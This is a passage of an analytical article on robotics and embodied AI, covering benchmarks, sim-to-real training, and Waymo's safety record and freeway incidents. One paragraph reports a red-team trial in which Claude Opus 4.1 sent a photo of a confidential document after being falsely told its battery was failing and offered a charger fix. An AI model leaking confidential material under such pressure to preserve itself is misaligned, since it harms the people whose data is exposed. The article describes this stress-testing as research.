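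He and colleagues report a broader trial that avoids the problem of selection. The SenseNova team had Astra attempt each of the 100 tasks once, within the official limit on movements, and it completed 37 percent. With 100 attempts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so that score is roughly level with the runner-up's 41 percent. Preparation and execution together averaged more than 400 minutes per task.

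Astra had no special training for these tasks, yet it nearly matched systems built for them. This is strong evidence against any version of Li's first claim in which general-purpose models lack a working grasp of the physical world. Astra also failed at almost two thirds of the tasks, so her claim about reliability still holds.

### Trials on real robots

In simulation, a slow model has no time limit for thinking. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes trials on eight real set-ups, including single and paired arms, a many-fingered hand, a mobile robot and a humanoid. Astra was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It also moved the camera to get a better view before acting, which is sensible when surfaces are hidden.

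On real hardware, Astra could no longer rely on extra movements to succeed, because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time. The demonstrations that had helped it in simulation were also expensive to record. The researchers built a prototype test in which the world keeps moving while the model computes its next action. In this test, Astra's observations could be out of date by the time it acted, and it sometimes lost track of the effects of its own actions, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

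Independent tests of real robots are scarce. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a researcher who ran a home-robot competition at Meta, explains that somebody has to buy the robots and put everything back after each attempt. About 60 teams entered the Meta competition, but the organisers briefly tried only three entries on a real robot. RoboArena, a newer project, relies on volunteers who compare pairs of models on real arms. Some volunteer teams didn't finish the evaluations they had agreed to do, and the site now marks models with few trials. The essay concludes that no robot model is clearly the best.

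Developers have run their own tests of robots in unfamiliar homes. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested robots running π0.5 in houses that were not in its training data. But a company that runs its own trial also chooses the chores and decides what counts as success. Li and her Stanford colleagues wrote in a July 2026 policy brief (Zhang et al.) that most robot demonstrations were still short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories.

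Li's fourth claim therefore holds for today's robots, but her forecast of decades is less certain. The best completion rate in her own group's competition almost quadrupled in a year, even though the test was harder. Nobody has yet shown how much of that improvement carries over to real kitchens.

### Copying a real task into simulation

Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, is betting that it can make simulation accurate enough for the improvement to carry over to real robots. World Labs (2026) announced on July 21 that it had bought SceniX, a startup that specialises in real-to-sim-to-real. Yunzhu Li, one of SceniX's founders, once worked in Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford. But SceniX first came to World Labs as a paying customer for Marble, according to TMTPost's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*, a Chinese transcript of an interview with Fei-Fei Li and Yunzhu Li.

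In the interview, Yunzhu Li explains what is wrong with training robots inside ordinary generated video. If a robot pushes an object and the object vanishes, the robot can't learn whether the push was right. He wants a simulation in which an action has the same result it would have in the real place.

To build one, the SceniX team records the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, then reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. Weight and friction are often uncertain, and cables and packaging bend in complicated ways, so the team combines several modelling methods. To check the simulation, it sends the same sequence of commands to the simulated robot and the real one and compares what happens. The test is demanding because nothing is corrected along the way, so any difference between the two tends to grow.

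Once the copy is good enough, the team varies the lighting, clutter, camera position, object positions and physical properties to produce thousands of versions. A robot model trains on these and then controls the real robot. World Labs says that models trained this way, with no real training data, ran five tasks for an hour each without human help. The tasks included threading a power cord around a refrigerator and moving test tubes into tight holders.

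These tasks are hard, and the success with cables is impressive because cables are difficult to simulate. But an hour is a short test. If each repetition took a minute, a robot with a 5 percent failure rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of 60 successes in a row (0.95⁶⁰). The claim of "no real training data" also needs qualifying, because the team records real demonstrations to build the simulation. Each simulated copy covers one task in one place, so the method has so far trained robots only for specific tasks and settings.

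The company also tested whether it could use simulation to evaluate robot models. It had several models at different stages of training pass a cube from one robot arm to the other. Each version did 2,000 trials in simulation and 100 on the real robot. Half the trials used cube positions like those in the version's training, and half used positions outside that range. Versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality, and failures occurred in similar places in both.

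As World Labs points out, such a simulator can be useful without predicting the exact success rate. It can pick out the versions worth testing on a real robot. But there were too few real trials to confirm the ranking in detail. If a model succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 50 trials has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. Two models have to differ by about 20 points for 50 trials each to reliably separate them. The test also used a rigid cube, which is much easier to simulate than a cable.

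Even World Labs' robot team expects robots to reach homes last. In the TMTPost interview, the two Lis put factories first, followed by places such as warehouses and restaurants. That order fits Fei-Fei Li's warning at Cisco and suggests narrow robots could become common long before general ones.

### Recognising danger and avoiding it

A robot can complete a task and still do harm. BEHAVIOR scores only whether the task's goals are met at the end, so a robot that breaks a vase on its way to the cupboard loses no points unless the vase is part of the task. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in 2025, tests whether models recognise instructions and situations that could injure someone, using material such as hospital injury reports. A robot needs this knowledge, but it may still move unsafely after identifying a hazard correctly.

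In Andon Labs' butter trials, models at first tried to drive the wheeled robot down stairs. After the team told them the robot had wheels, they began to avoid stairs but often couldn't tell stairs from a ramp. Sometimes a model tried to warn people about stairs, drove closer to take a photograph, and went over the edge. It had recognised the danger but lacked the spatial control to avoid it.

The team also put Claude Opus 4.1 under pressure by leading it to believe that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken. They offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a colleague's laptop screen. The screen showed a document marked confidential, and Claude sent the picture. Sharrock and colleagues note that the model may not have understood what the document was. This is only one case, but it shows how poor vision can be mistaken for poor judgement.

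Berman and colleagues point out that an arm bolted to a bench doesn't have to keep its balance, so even a slow language model could operate one in a laboratory or small factory. They conclude that even modest gains in manipulation matter for safety, because a model that can reliably move objects can also do physical damage.

### When a simulation stands in for the world

World models add another danger, which Li and her Stanford co-authors describe in their brief. Rules for AI have mostly concerned what a system generates or may do. Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators must also ask whether a simulated environment is valid, because developers use it in place of the physical world. If the simulation contains an error, every robot trained in it and every safety certificate that relies on it "inherits the flaw silently".

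For example, a robot could learn to hold the empty 300-gram cup by pressing with 3 newtons from each side, which is just enough if the simulated coefficient of friction is 0.5. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the same grip can support only 2.4 newtons of the cup's 2.9-newton weight, and the cup slips.

If a developer trains and tests a robot in the same flawed simulation, the robot will pass every time. The brief compares this to teaching to a flawed test. Its example is a car that learns to drive too fast in the rain because the model understates the risk of skidding, and then scores well because it is tested in the same model.

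Varying the physics during training, as SceniX does, partly solves this problem. If the simulated friction ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot would have to press with about 5 newtons to hold the cup every time, and it would hold the real cup too. But this only protects against errors in the properties that someone thought to vary.

The brief concludes that no existing benchmark is good enough for approving a world model for safety-critical use. Until better methods exist, it recommends that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests and that developers not be the only judges of their own systems. It also recommends that outsiders both set the test conditions and run the tests. This will be difficult because the most useful simulator for a particular robot is often the manufacturer's own, which depends on confidential details of the robot's sensors and known failures.

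Li was chief executive of World Labs when she co-wrote this advice, and her company's robot work only partly follows it. The 100 real trials for each version of the cube robot are the kind of field test the brief calls for. But World Labs built the simulation, trained the robots, chose the task and reported the results.

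## Machines in daily use: self-driving cars and working robots

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers every day, so they have a long and partly public record outside the laboratory. In her Cisco talk, Li compared robots with these cars. She considers the robots' task harder because they have to touch things.

### From a desert race to paid rides

Li counts about 20 years from the 2005 DARPA race to Waymo's commercial service, according to *Dr. Fei Fei Li on World Models*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered prize money for a vehicle that could cross the desert without a driver. In the first race, in 2004, the best vehicle covered less than 8 of roughly 140 miles. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team won.

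In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles a year later and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The dates after 2009 come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that American car insurers fund.

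The wait was 15 years for driverless rides in one city and 20 for rides that included freeways. Engineers grade automation from 0 to 5, and Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere under all conditions, do not exist yet. A general-purpose robot would be the equivalent of a Level 5 car, while a robot that does a few chores in buildings its maker knows well would be closer to Level 4. Li's comparison therefore implies a much longer wait for the general-purpose robot.

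### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer causing a serious injury or death.

To get the first figure, the company counts every crash in which one of its cars made contact and anyone was hurt, including people outside the car, no matter who was at fault. It takes these from the reports that it must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. For the human rate it uses police records from the same areas and the same types of road, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate on the assumption that the police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes. The result is 0.67 injury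 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for people:

reduction = 1 − 0.67/3.77 ≈ 0.82.

Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The correction for unreported crashes makes a modest difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles and the reduction 74 percent.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction (%) |
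|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 |

Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, while the human rate varies by a factor of more than three. The reduction in each city therefore depends mostly on how dangerous its human drivers are, or on how completely local police record crashes.

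The best outside check is the IIHS study. Its researchers took the crash reports that self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was thus 68 percent lower. Its injury-crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, with Waymo's rate only 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

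The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because nobody is inside to get hurt. The effect is sizeable, since only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 were with passengers, according to a California State Assembly paper. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82 percent. Empty seats can't explain a drop of that size in airbag deployments.

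The human average also includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The age of the cars does not matter much. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 percent fewer than recent models. Nobody has a good estimate of how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

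Waymo's advantage is largest where a driver has to predict what others will do. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Smart Cities Dive reports that in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 percent less often. Many of the remaining injuries therefore probably come from people driving into a Waymo.

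Avoiding a cyclist at a junction takes a fair amount of spatial intelligence in Li's sense, because the system has to locate moving things in three dimensions, predict where they will go and act in time. Engineers have made that ability reliable enough to beat the average person on ordinary city streets, but Waymo's cars can still request information from remote staff in unusual situations. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), calls the result "highly automated" rather than autonomous. The crash statistics cover cars and staff together, so they don't show how often advice from a person prevented a crash.

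### Cones, floods and dead traffic lights

In the year these figures came out, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* records one such event in Phoenix on April 11 and five on April 19. Each time, a car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a freeway construction zone. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, according to The Washington Times (2026).

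Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles in June to correct their software. The fix for this recall, the company's sixth, was still under development, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In May the company had also recalled thousands of cars because they might drive onto flooded roads. These and other incidents led the federal government to start work on new safety requirements for driverless vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

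Freeway rides began to return in late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo had worked with the same highway patrol on procedures for driverless freeway travel before launching the service.

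On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

The ban doesn't contradict the safety figures, because those figures exclude freeways. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets and says it has driven too few freeway miles to make the comparison there. The IIHS study covers a period before driverless freeway service began. Freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Even if the figures included freeways, a car that drove through a closed work zone without hitting anyone wouldn't raise the crash rate.

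Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, said in response to the IIHS results that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is sound advice about city streets, but there was no such body of data for freeways, and regulators had evidence of a repeated fault there that an earlier correction had not fixed. Reimer also urges caution about the averages because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes miles from three years ago less representative of its current cars.

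Shared software also changes how mistakes spread. If one human driver in a thousand overlooks a closure sign, a thousand drivers will produce about one intrusion, but a software fault that makes a fleet's cars misread the sign may affect every car that comes along. The incidents fit this pattern, with five in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day around San Francisco and three on November 5. An average over many places and months can hide such clusters, which matter to road crews.

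Only some of these failures support Li's first claim, that AI lacks a reliable understanding of the physical world. According to the recall report, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* connects the second cause with the cars that drove between cones. The gaps between those cones were evidently wide enough for a car, so a system could have measured them perfectly and still gone through. A row of cones is a barrier by convention. A chatbot could explain that convention, and knowing it is closer to knowing a language than to knowing geometry.

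The other failures are also mixed. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions trouble with school buses and with a San Francisco blackout that knocked out traffic signals. Both situations depend heavily on traffic rules. A flooded road is the best example of what Li describes, because the driver can't see how deep the water is and has to judge whether the car can get through. Together, the incidents suggest that a machine needs both physical and social knowledge, and that better 3D models would supply only part of it.

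### Will robots take as long?

The early history of self-driving cars shows that one year of rapid progress doesn't mean a public service is close. Between 2004 and 2005, the number of vehicles that finished DARPA's desert race went from none to five, but driverless taxis were still 15 years away. The best completion rate in Li's household-robot competition almost quadrupled between 2025 and 2026. If that competition is comparable to the desert race, the same 15-year delay would bring the first limited public service with household robots around 2040.

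Much of the delay came from rare events and from things a desert course doesn't have, such as school buses. Developers had to find unusual situations, record or simulate them, and then show that the car could cope. Better algorithms shorten only some of that work. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles. If a new car crashed at the same rate, the probability that it would drive m million miles without such a crash would be e^(−0.21m), which falls to 5 percent at about 14 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive about that far without a serious crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its car was safer than people. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take almost three years to do this, however good their software was.

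But robot developers are starting with AI models far more capable than anything car developers had in 2005. Car companies spent part of their 15 years on methods that the field later replaced, because the switch to neural networks that followed AlexNet was still seven years away when they began. A robotics company can now begin with a model that already recognises most household objects and follows spoken instructions. GPT-6 Astra completed 37 percent of the competition's simulated chores without special training for them.

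Mistakes also have different consequences for robots and cars. A robot arm that isn't sure where a cup is can usually stop and look again, but a car at 65 miles an hour can't safely do that. Developers can therefore release a robot that fails often, as long as its failures do little harm. That is harder to ensure in a home, where a robot that has to touch things could hurt a child or a pet.

Expansion may also go faster than the first launch. Waymo took two years to expand from its first city to its second, then one year for each of the next two. By November 2026 it was operating in 13 areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 according to Potter.

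Li's comparison also relies on a single company, Waymo. Cruise, once Waymo's main American rival, lost its California permits and stopped its service in 2023. Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. Measured by either company, the wait would be longer than 20 years. The comparison is good evidence that dependable service comes long after an impressive demonstration, though it doesn't reliably predict how many years later. The change in methods is a reason to expect a shorter wait for robots with limited jobs.

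### Robots that already earn their keep

Robots were handling objects commercially long before cars drove themselves. General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, lifting hot metal parts out of a casting machine. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. Most of them repeat programmed movements on parts that arrive in the same place and orientation each time.

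This complicates Li's ranking of cars as easier than robots. Manipulation is easy enough to automate in controlled surroundings, and driving took so long partly because nobody controls a city street. Handling unfamiliar objects in places that nobody has arranged for the robot remains unsolved.

Warehouse robots fall between the two. Amazon said in the summer of 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these robots carry shelves or carts across the floor, so, like cars, they move on a surface and avoid contact. Picking individual products off a shelf is harder. Vulcan, an Amazon robot with a sense of touch, could handle about three quarters of the types of item in the company's warehouses when Amazon introduced it that year, and it passes the rest to a person. That rate is profitable because a failure takes only a few seconds of a worker's time.

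Humanoid robots have also done paid work, on a much smaller scale. The startup Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of running time. That is about 72 parts an hour, but the robots did only one task at one site, which is far from general-purpose work.

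Robots are reaching homes last, as World Labs' robot team expects. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. For chores that NEO hasn't learned, the owner can let a 1X employee see through its cameras and steer it. These sessions also produce the recordings of actions that Li says robots lack. Because they let a stranger see inside the customer's home, they are an early test of her principle that developers should use data only with permission.

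These figures are from 2025 and come from companies with robots to sell or share prices to support. Self-driving cars are better documented, but IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their mileage. Likewise, a count of parts loaded isn't enough to judge a robot's reliability. A buyer would also need to know how many attempts it made, how many failed and how often a person stepped in.

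With that reservation, deployment so far fits the expectation in PYMNTS's report of the talk that early value will come where surroundings are well defined and errors are manageable. But a setting can meet one condition without the other. Vulcan keeps errors manageable by handing difficult items to people. A freeway seems well defined because it has marked lanes and no pedestrians, but a crew can close a lane overnight, and an error on a freeway can kill someone.

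Selection also explains part of the agreement. Companies put machines where they expect them to work, so successes will cluster in easy places whether or not the machines could cope with harder ones. Waymo's published comparison, for example, comes from cities with almost no snow, so it doesn't show how its cars would do on ice. The company planned to reach more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, including London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left and the signs are different. Crash rates from those two cities would help show how much the cars' skill depends on the places Waymo chose first.
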